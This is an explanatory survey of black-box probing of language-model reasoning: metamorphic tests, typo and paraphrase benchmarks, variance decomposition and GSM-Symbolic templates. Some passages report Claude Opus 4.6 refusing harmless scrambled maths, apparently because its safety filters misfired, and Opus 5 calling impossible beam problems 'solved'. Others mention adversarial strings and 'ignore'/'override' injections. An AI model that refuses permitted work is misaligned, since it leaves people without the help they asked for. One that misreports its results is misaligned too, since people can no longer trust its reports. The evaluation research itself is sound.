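# Black-box probing of reasoning failures and cognitive biases in language models

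## What a black-box probe is and how it works

A black-box probe tests a language model using only its inputs and outputs, not its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the values it computes while processing a text). The tester asks the model a question, changes the question in one controlled way, asks again, and infers from any difference between the answers what the model was relying on. Researchers use these probes mainly to look for reasoning failures, which are answers that depart systematically from what the given information supports, and cognitive biases, which are systematic shifts in judgment caused by something that should not affect it.

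A tester can't learn much about how a model reached an answer from one correct response. Suppose a model gives the right total for a school problem about a farmer with 12 sheep. It may have calculated the total, or it may have repeated a solution from its training data. If the tester changes 12 to 17 and the model still gives the old total, the second explanation becomes much more likely. The deliberate change is called a perturbation, and the original problem is the control condition.

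The method comes from software testing, where engineers have long had to check programs without knowing the correct output. Many of the specific changes come from experimental psychology.

### How a model answers, and why the answer varies

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. A sampling step picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The temperature setting controls how often the sampling step picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one.

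Two runs of the same prompt can differ by chance, and in practice this often happens even at temperature 0, which should prevent it. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". This happens because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and a server adds in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling at once. With code that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical.

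Small differences of this kind matter more when a model writes a long chain of thought, the series of steps leading to its answer. Researchers first got models to write chains of thought by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which was enough to produce multi-step reasoning in sufficiently large models (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*). Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before every answer, or only before hard ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

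Testers cannot always set the temperature to 0. Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as an unsupported setting for OpenAI's o3-generation reasoning models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting without returning an error. Testers can instead run each version of a question several times and check whether any difference between versions exceeds the variation between identical runs.

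### What the tester can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the output, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as log-probabilities. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights and activations, and lets the tester retrain the model on new data.

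A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a given output. It can reveal changes that don't appear in the text. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 before a change and 0.55 after it. At temperature 0 the printed answer is "yes" both times, but the natural log-probability falls from about −0.05 to −0.60. A tester with only the text would need to sample many answers to notice the difference. Log-probabilities are strictly grey-box information, but several interfaces have returned them with ordinary replies, and some otherwise black-box studies use them.

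Log-probabilities have become harder to get from commercial models. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Anthropic has never supplied them, that OpenAI stopped with its GPT-5 models, and that Google gives them for only the 20 most likely tokens. User reports are less consistent. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* had been getting them from GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off until the requests began to fail. Another, in the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older 2.5 Flash had.

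Testers also have only partial access to chains of thought. The big providers show a summary, which, as O'Reilly points out, makes it harder to tell whether the model misread the question, made a mistake in its reasoning or happened to sample a wrong last token. Testers can't always switch the reasoning off to see what it contributes. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that thinking is always on in these two models and that a request to disable it returns an error. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have none of these limits, which is one reason so many detailed experiments use them even when stronger commercial models exist.

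Working from text alone has practical advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum an auditor needs, and notes that the same test works on any model, survives a change of architecture, and is easy to repeat. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, accept that querying a model is useful but argue that it leaves too much out. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the result depends on which ones the tester thought of. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Both points apply to reasoning probes. A probe can show that a particular change to the input affects the model's answers on certain questions, but a broader claim needs more kinds of questions or another kind of evidence.

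### Reasoning failure, bias, ignorance and chance

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), the broadest recent survey of the field, defines a reasoning failure as any response that diverges significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness. That definition is a little too broad for diagnosis, because it includes errors that come from ignorance. A model that gives the wrong boiling point for an obscure compound may have reasoned well from a false belief. The narrower definition, a systematic departure from what the given information supports, excludes such cases. To apply it, the tester either supplies every fact the answer needs or checks separately that the model has them.

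The tester also has to rule out chance. If a model gets a sum wrong in one run out of twenty, that error doesn't establish a pattern. Errors are systematic if they recur when the tester repeats the question, or if they lean in one direction across many questions.

Identifying a cognitive bias also requires a norm for what should affect the answer. For example, if a model's estimate of a river's length rises after the prompt mentions a large, unrelated number, the norm is that unrelated numbers carry no information about rivers. Psychologists worked out most of these norms in experiments on people. If readers can reasonably dispute the norm, they can also dispute whether the shift in the answers is a bias, even when the shift itself is clear.

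Song and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, a model plainly does badly at a task, for example by scoring 50% on every version of a test. In the second, its performance looks adequate but is unstable under perturbation, meaning small changes to the questions. Such a model might score 95% on the published version of a test and 70% on a rewording. An ordinary benchmark would miss this second kind of failure because it asks each question in only one form, so finding it requires perturbing the questions.

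The survey classes cognitive biases as fundamental failures and attributes them to the text models learn from, the order in which the architecture processes words, and training on the preferences of human raters who have biases themselves. These explanations may well be right, but they concern how a model was built and trained, which a change in its answers cannot establish on its own.

### Three designs

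In software engineering, an oracle is a way to decide whether a program's output is correct, and the oracle problem is that many programs have none. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way around this problem. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that the tester asks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a set way, instead of asking what the right output is. For example, negating a number should not change its square, so a squaring program that returns different results for 7 and −7 has a fault. The tester can know this without knowing what 7 squared is.

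In symbols, let *f* be the system, *x* the original input and *x′* the changed one. A metamorphic relation is a condition on *x*, *x′*, *f(x)* and *f(x′)* together that any correct system must meet. Black-box probes of reasoning use three such conditions:

- The answer should stay the same, *f(x′) = f(x)*. This goes with a meaning-preserving perturbation, such as a paraphrase or a distractor (added text that should not affect the answer).
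- The answer should change in a known direction. The perturbation is meaning-changing: a new number calls for a new total, and a complaint at the end of a review should not make it count as more favourable.
- No valid answer exists any longer, because the tester has removed a needed fact or added an impossible condition, and the model should say so.

The first two reached language research largely through CheckList, a testing method that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted from software engineering. The paper calls them invariance tests and directional expectation tests, and adds a third type, the minimum functionality test, which is a batch of simple questions with known answers. It tested systems from 2019 and 2020, years before chatbots were in general use. In an invariance test that swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines ("Cuba" for "Canada"),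 the classification from Google's commercial sentiment analyser changed in 20.8% of cases. In a directional expectation test that added a phrase such as "You are lame", the same system rated the tweet noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues' results on duplicate questions are an even stronger argument for directional tests. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were about 91% accurate on a standard test of whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues took pairs of duplicates and changed a name in one question, so that one asked about Donald Trump and the other about John Green. BERT still labelled the pairs as duplicates in 35.1% of cases, and RoBERTa in 30.1%. An invariance test would have missed this error, because a system that ignores names passes every test in which names should not matter. A directional test would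 miss the opposite error, in which a system changes its answer after any edit, so using both kinds of test guards against both errors.

Automated tests of the first two kinds have since grown very large, and the largest show the approach's main weakness, which is that many reported violations are not real faults. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran some 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2, using 36 relations. On average, 18% of tests ended in a violation, and for some relations as many as 80% did. But when they checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In the rest, an automatic misspelling or paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. If that proportion held throughout, the true average would be closer to 11%. Claims that a change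 preserves meaning therefore need checking, preferably by having people read the altered questions.

CheckList had no separate category for questions without an answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, give a careful current example of a probe that uses such questions. They asked 12 recent models for engineering quantities, some of them for steel beams loaded beyond the point of collapse and turbine disks spinning faster than their burst speed. For such a beam, one of the requested quantities, the bending moment left after unloading, has no valid value, so the right response was to mark the problem as one the model could not solve.

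Two controls make the results interpretable. Solvable problems from the same generator showed whether a model rejected too much, and separate questions tested whether it could calculate the collapse load. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beams, but the first control showed that it rejected too much, since it also rejected 18 of the 38 solvable problems. Anthropic's Opus 5 had the opposite problem. It solved all 20 valid beams but rejected only 1 of 20 impossible ones. Ignorance of the limit does not explain this, because the model calculated the limit well enough in all 10 separate questions. In one reply, it noted that the load was 30% beyond collapse, but still gave a bending moment and reported the problem "solved".

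The task may have been unclear, since three of the four quantities were still answerable beyond collapse, one status had to cover all four, and the text left an assumption about the beam's support unstated. But when Yang and Wang spelled out the support rule, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20. They then wrote new problems that declared all data exact, and one version asked only whether the design was feasible. In that version, Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design they were given, including designs they had accepted when asked for a full answer, and raised no false alarms. So both models could judge feasibility, but the form of the request determined whether that judgment affected the reply. Not all current models showed this weakness. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible items in the two main sets and no solvable ones.

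### Changes that carry a meaning

Semantically meaningful perturbations are more informative than others. A perturbation is semantically meaningful when a reader can describe it as a change in content, such as a new number, a different goal or a suggested estimate, so that a norm determines whether and how the answer should change. For example, changing the name in the Quora pairs tests whether the model matches the general wording of two questions and neglects whom they are about, and a failure is direct evidence that it does. The most precise version is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one relevant fact and as little else as possible.

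A computer can optimise a string of meaningless characters until it makes the model answer wrongly. The string can work very reliably, but nobody can say how the model interpreted it or which step of the reasoning it disturbed, so the failure supports no particular account of the reasoning. A typo is an intermediate case. The answer should clearly stay the same, so a failure shows fragility, but it gives little evidence about what the model was reasoning from.

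Optimised strings are used mostly in security research, where an attacker searches for any input that produces a forbidden result, such as instructions for a weapon, and needs to succeed only once. In a probe, the tester fixes the change in advance, applies it to a whole set of questions and compares the failure rate with that of a control. One success in 10,000 attempts is enough for an attacker, but a tester would treat it as a negligible failure rate. Yang and Wang fixed the files and the decision rule for their follow-up experiment before the first call to a model, and later reported that the result had not met the rule.

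Attacks and probes overlap. A researcher may search for the wording that most damages reasoning, much as an attacker would, and then probe the model by testing that wording, with a control, on questions not used in the search. Misleading or insistent text in a prompt can be part of an attack or a probe, depending on whether the tester wants a forbidden output or an estimate of how far the text changes ordinary answers.

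Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, gives testers another reason to change questions. A model trained on a question may answer it from memory, which it cannot do if the numbers are new. But a lower score on the new version has at least two possible explanations, because the model may have relied on memory for the original or the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. Casper and colleagues list contamination among the problems that are harder to avoid without access to the training data, which black-box testers lack. Testers can write both versions from scratch, so that neither can have been in the data, or choose new numbers that keep the arithmetic equally difficult.

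Newly written questions can also contain clues to their answers. Yang and Wang checked whether the stated load or speed alone could predict which of their problems were impossible. The scores were between 0.48 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. On the problems from their earlier study, the scores were 0.94 to 1.00, so a model could have passed the earlier test by rejecting problems with large numbers.

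### From changed answers to a finding

Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a model, adds an irrelevant sentence to each, and puts them again. The model answers 90 correctly before the change and 84 after it. The two totals conceal some of what happened:

| | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | 80 | 10 |
| **Wrong before** | 4 | 6 |

The model went from right to wrong on 10 questions and from wrong to right on 4. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes between two versions. If we count only changes between right and wrong, the flip rate here is 14%, more than twice the six-point drop in accuracy. It would be higher if the model gave two different wrong answers to any of the six questions in the last cell. A stricter score, which credits a question only when the model answers both versions correctly, would be 80.

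To see whether the drop could be chance, the tester can use McNemar's exact test. It sets aside the 86 questions whose correctness did not change, because they don't show whether the added sentence helps or hurts. If the sentence were as likely to help as to hurt, each of the 14 flips would be like a fair coin toss. The probability of 10 or more losses in 14 tosses is 1,471/16,384, or about 0.09. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a *p*-value of about 0.18. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the drop could well be chance.

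The *p*-value depends on the flips and hardly at all on the totals. If the model had lost 6 questions and gained none, accuracy would have fallen by the same six points, but *p* would have been about 0.03. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, 100 lost and 40 gained, *p* would be below 0.00001. A *p*-value of 0.18 from 100 questions is weak evidence that the sentence is harmless, so the sensible next step is to test more questions. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same test to models that read breast X-rays, using reworded questions and shuffled answer options. When one model judged breast density, its accuracy moved by only 1.8 points, but the imbalance between gains and losses was statistically significant.

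The test does not show how many of the 14 flips the added sentence caused. Replies vary between identical runs, so some answers would have flipped even if the tester had asked the original questions twice. If two runs of the unchanged set already differ on 12 questions, a flip rate of 14% is little evidence that the added sentence had an effect, but if they differ on only one, the sentence caused most of the flips.

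## Typos, spacing and paraphrase in standard benchmarks

The simplest way to perturb a benchmark is to change the spelling, spacing or wording of its questions while keeping their meaning. Few would dispute that such changes should not affect the answers. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, something is at fault, though it may be the scoring rather than the model.

### Early results on prompt format

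The first large effects came from layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used rules to generate equivalent layouts for the same prompt, varying capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after labels such as "Passage". They tested these on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points of accuracy. The largest gap was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

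Layout also affected which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout about 14% of the time.

For most of these scores, software compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the valid options and took the highest, instead of reading a written answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that this kind of scoring exaggerates the problem. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model read Gemma-2's written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell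 to half a point. The ranking of four open-weight models also varied less across templates. The average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

Better scoring made the totals more stable, but individual answers still changed. Human annotators marked a sample of the answers, and only 73% of questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues treat that as high agreement, but it also means that whether the model was right depended on the template for the other 27%. The gains and losses on those questions largely cancelled out in the average.

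### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench*, by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) at Meta, covers more kinds of change and more recent models. The October 2026 version uses eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are GSM8K, where the model writes out solutions to school maths problems, and HumanEval, where it writes short programs. The models tested are OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have since had several successors.

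The changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or drop common words such as "of".
- Prompt padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Prompt augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question, by changing its vocabulary, its grammar or whatever it likes.

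Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether questions could still be answered after the four riskiest word-level changes. It compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and found that five had lost crucial information. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The few failures came from edits such as splitting the phrase "greater than". Cho and colleagues' automatic tests had a much worse record.

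However, edits that preserve the answer to a question can still make the question harder to read. The default typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than most people's. The results therefore apply to heavily damaged text, and ordinary typing errors would probably reduce performance less.

The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the six multiple-choice benchmarks for five of the eight models.

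| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Each group's figure is the loss under the most damaging change in that group, so the averages of 2.58 and 5.13 are averages of worst cases. Picking the worst of several noisy measurements tends to produce a loss even when none of the changes has an effect. Averaged over all 15 changes, the loss is about 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was run with its reasoning kept to a minimum, so its figure is weak evidence of how the model performs with full reasoning.

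Typos lowered scores far more than paraphrase did. They lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points and the open-weight models' scores by between 7 and 9.3, while the most damaging paraphrase lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and no open-weight model's by more than 1.2. Models may cope well with new wordings, or GPT-4o's rewording may have made the questions easier by putting them into the standard prose that language models handle best. Two of the Llama models scored two or three points higher on the paraphrased questions than on the originals, which gives the second explanation some support. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.66 points on paraphrased questions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 because the loss varied so much between benchmarks.

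Some of the largest losses probably have little to do with understanding the question. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks at both ends lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%, and a model that merely failed to understand the question should not do much worse. The scoring software accepted an answer only if the model put it inside a particular pair of tags, so the most likely explanation is that many replies contained no answer the software could read. Hua and colleagues had identified this problem in earlier work.

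Writing out a chain of thought protected Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly against three of the most harmful word-level changes. The model lost 2.38 points with a chain of thought and 2.79 without. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar limit for the older GPT-4o on 100 GSM8K problems. A chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on clean text from 42% to 90%, but swapping letters in some of the words reduced that accuracy to 70%.

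A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure excludes GPT-5 and Claude and counts any change of order, however small. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, equivalent to one or two such swaps per benchmark. Padding with line breaks changed the order much more, giving a correlation of 0.63. A lead of a point or two on one version of a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, but wide leads mostly remain after these changes.

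### Difficulty and wording as shares of variance

A model's answers vary in correctness because some questions are harder for it than others, and because rewording a question can change whether it answers correctly. An accuracy score mixes these two effects. Romanou and colleagues separate them with the law of total variance.

Let *Yᵢⱼ* be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly in wording *j*, and 0 if it does not. Let *pᵢ* be the share of wordings in which it gets question *i* right, and *p̄* the average of all the *pᵢ*. The distance of any one answer from the overall average has two parts:

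*Yᵢⱼ − p̄ = (Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p̄)*

Now square both sides and average over all the answers. The cross term, which multiplies the two brackets together, disappears, because within each question the values of *Yᵢⱼ − pᵢ* add up to zero. A set of zeros and ones with mean *pᵢ* has variance *pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)*, which leaves:

*total variance = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²*

The average of *pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)* is the variance within questions, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to the prompt. The average of *(pᵢ − p̄)²* is the variance between questions, which reflects how hard each question is for this model. Brittleness is the within-question variance divided by the total variance.

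Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each and gets them right 4, 0, 2 and 3 times:

| Question | Correct out of 4 | *pᵢ* | *pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)* | *(pᵢ − p̄)²* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.191 |
| B | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.316 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.004 |
| D | 3 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.035 |
| Average | | 0.5625 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

The total variance is 0.109 + 0.137 = 0.246, and the brittleness is 0.109/0.246, or 0.44. Questions A and B add nothing to the within-question part because rewording them never changed the result.

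By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Wording accounted for more than half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty was the larger source on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

Readers need the flip rate alongside these shares, because a share can be large when very few answers flip. A model might get 98 of 100 questions right in every wording and the other two right in half the wordings. Its accuracy is 99%, the total variance is 0.0099, and the within-question variance is 0.005, so its brittleness is 0.51. A weaker model might get 50 questions always right, 40 always wrong and 10 right half the time. Five times as many of its questions depend on the wording, but its brittleness is only 0.10, because differences in difficulty account for most of the variance.

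The share also depends on what the tester chose to vary, so no single figure describes how much wording matters in general. Heavier typos would raise it automatically, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a different design, in which a panel of three judges assessed answers to 141 safety questions. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, and differences between the judges accounted for 43.8%.

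### Separating wording from chance

Brittlebench is also limited because each model answered each version of a question only once. The model might answer question C in the table correctly every time in two particular wordings, or it might get it right half the time in any wording. The four recorded answers look the same in both cases, and the formula attributes all of the variation to the prompt.

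Repeated runs would separate the variance due to difficulty, wording, and variation between identical runs. Romanou and colleagues assume that variation between identical runs is negligible at or near temperature 0, and they call their prompt component an upper bound if it is not. Identical runs can differ even at temperature 0, so this caveat is needed.

Evidence on the size of this third part is mixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions across many benchmarks. Rerunning a model typically produced more noise than the choice of test questions. On MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, the noise from rerunning was usually more than twice as large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in creative writing tasks to repeated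 sampling from the same model, and warns that testing with one sample per prompt can make this variance look like an effect of the prompt.

In *FormInv* (2026), on the other hand, chance explains very little. The study reworded mathematical theorems and took eight answers to each version. Of the theorems that Claude Haiku handled correctly in their original form, 37.5% flipped when reworded. For 35.4% of these theorems, the flip was systematic, meaning that at most two of the eight answers were right. For the stronger Claude Sonnet, the figures were 12.8% and 10.6%. The remaining flips, about two percentage points for each model, looked random.

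The Brittlebench shares could therefore be close to the true effect of wording or well above it. Running a sample of the original questions several times would show which is true, with much less work than repeating the whole experiment.

### Scrambled competition problems

Typos are haphazard, so a tester can't always be sure that they left the important information intact. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, which Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) first released in April, avoids this by using 13 transformations that a short program can reverse exactly. Its problems come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

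Some transformations are mild, such as putting "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers. Others reverse the letters of every word, interleave the problem with a second one letter by letter, or write it into a grid that has to be read back and forth. When the text needed decoding, the prompt included the rule in plain English and an instruction to recover the problem before solving it.

GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had small average drops in accuracy, of 3% and 8%. The open-weight Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. They can't confirm this from outside, but a refusal is a different problem from a mathematical error, though both count as wrong answers in an accuracy score.

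The benchmark seems to measure, in large part, how well a model can decode the text. Two of the grids contain the same problem, written along the rows in one and down the columns in the other. On the 2024 problems, Gemini solved 99% in the first layout and 65% in the second, while Qwen3 fell from 16% to about 1%. The mathematics is identical, so the difference must come from recovering the text. Reading down a column is awkward for a model that receives its input as tokens, because the letters it needs are scattered among pieces of other words. The open-weight models did reasonably well when the transformation only replaced whole words, which also suggests that decoding is a large part of the difficulty.

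The 32,000-token limit also contributed to the failures, because the test counted any reply that reached it as a failure. On one grid task, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and solved none of the problems. It may have got stuck on the decoding and never reached the mathematics. A cleaner design would have the model write out the decoded problem and count errors in the mathematics only where that text was correct.

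To isolate reasoning, Golikov and colleagues instead put several unaltered problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models were less accurate on that problem when others came before it. Because the models had no altered text to decode, this is better evidence of a weakness in reasoning, specifically in long replies, but it does not test the effect of surface form.

### Perturbations graded by severity

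Most of these studies apply each change at one strength. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, increased the strength in steps to find where each model starts to fail. The tests were based on the 100 school maths problems that underlie the GSM-Symbolic benchmark. A language model generated variants in seven families at five levels of strength, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473 tests.

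Six of the seven families keep the answer the same: paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding with inessential detail, and conflicting instructions. For all of these except conflicting instructions, the level depends on the proportion of the text that changed, regardless of the generating model's target level. The seventh family makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is that it cannot be answered.

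The collapse point is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own accuracy on the unaltered problems:

*collapse point = the smallest k for which acc(Lₖ) < 0.8 × acc(L₀)*

Here *acc(Lₖ)* is the accuracy at level *k*, and *L₀* is the set of original problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, started at 98%, so it counts as collapsed when its accuracy falls below 78.4%. Microsoft's small phi4-mini started at 72.3%, so its threshold is 57.8%. Setting the threshold relative to each model's baseline allows comparison between models of different ability. However, it reduces a whole curve to one number, and a model that falls to 79% of its baseline counts as collapsed while one that falls to 81% does not.

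None of the four models collapsed under paraphrase or formatting changes, even at the highest level. Typing errors made only phi4-mini collapse, at level 2. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 1 when the problem contained irrelevant sentences and at level 3 under padding, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not collapse under either at any level. Surface changes to school maths problems hardly affected these two stronger models, a more favourable result than Brittlebench's.

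All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions, though the two stronger ones did so only at level 5. How a model should respond is less clear here than with typos. At the upper levels, the added text contains commands such as "ignore" or "override", and a model that obeys them may be following what looks like the user's latest request. In that case, a wrong total doesn't show that the model failed to work out the right one.

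The weakest results came from problems with impossible premises, such as someone working 30 hours in a single day. The three commercial models flagged the impossibility in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise usually calculated an answer anyway. phi4-mini, the worst of the four at ordinary problems, flagged it in 47%. A lack of permission to refuse can't explain the result, because the prompt told every model not to invent an answer if the scenario was impossible. A general reluctance to refuse can't explain it either, because all four recognised missing information in at least 92% of cases.

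These five levels are different kinds of unanswerable question, not increasing amounts of one thing, so the collapse point has little meaning for this family. Golsefid also used GPT-4o-mini to grade the refusals without checking its grades against human ones. The models are small or old by current standards, and the best of the newer models in Yang and Wang's engineering tests did not show this weakness.

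### What surface changes can diagnose

In Brittlebench, word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's HumanEval score from 47.6% to 1.8%. Romanou and colleagues examined the programs and found that models had copied the damaged words into the code, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". These programs could not run even though their logic was often sound, so a large drop in score does not necessarily mean that a model has lost the ability to work out what a program should do.

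In a multiple-choice test, the model's reply may be a single letter, with nothing else to inspect. If the model loses a point when typos are added, it may have misread a word, reasoned incorrectly or answered in the wrong format, or the loss may be due to chance. Good controls can rule out chance, but not the other three explanations.

The drop measures the reliability of the score, meaning how far it would move if the same questions were typed differently. Testers also need that figure for probes that change the content of the questions. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing any such change with a paraphrase that alters a similar fraction of the tokens. If changing the patient's sex in a set of medical questions flips 10% of the answers, and a paraphrase of the same size flips 9%, there is little reason to attribute the flips to the patient's sex.

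## School maths with new numbers and irrelevant clauses

Changing the numbers in a problem tests reasoning more directly than changing its spelling, because the right answer changes too. But scores can also drop because the arithmetic is harder, not only because memorised answers no longer work.

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper from Apple (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The paper concluded that the language models of the time were matching problems to similar ones in their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. Its results with new numbers only weakly support that conclusion. Adding irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, but for strong models much of that effect may come from clauses that a reasonable reader would think relevant.

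### How the templates work

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates, replacing the names and numbers with variables. Each variable has a permitted range, and extra conditions keep the answers sensible, for example by requiring a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, divided into 50 test sets of 100. They then tested 25 models on these sets, with eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step in every prompt.

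In one template, someone gets out *x* building blocks, *y* stuffed animals and *z* stacking rings for a nephew, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total number of toys to *t*. The tube therefore holds *t − x − y − z* balls, which is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 in the original problem and 238 − 71 − 47 − 30 = 90 in one of the variants. The method is the same in both, so a model that answered 14 to the variant would clearly be repeating a memorised answer.

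Wrong answers are often less clear-cut. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) includes a reply to this variant from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 from that to get −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. Neither the addition error nor the reversed subtraction looks like a memorised solution.

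Other versions of the test change the number of conditions. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call is charged at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the correct answer is $31. An easier version removes the price drop, which makes the answer $36. A harder version, called P1, adds a second drop to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The hardest, P2, also takes 25% off bills over $10, for a total of $18.

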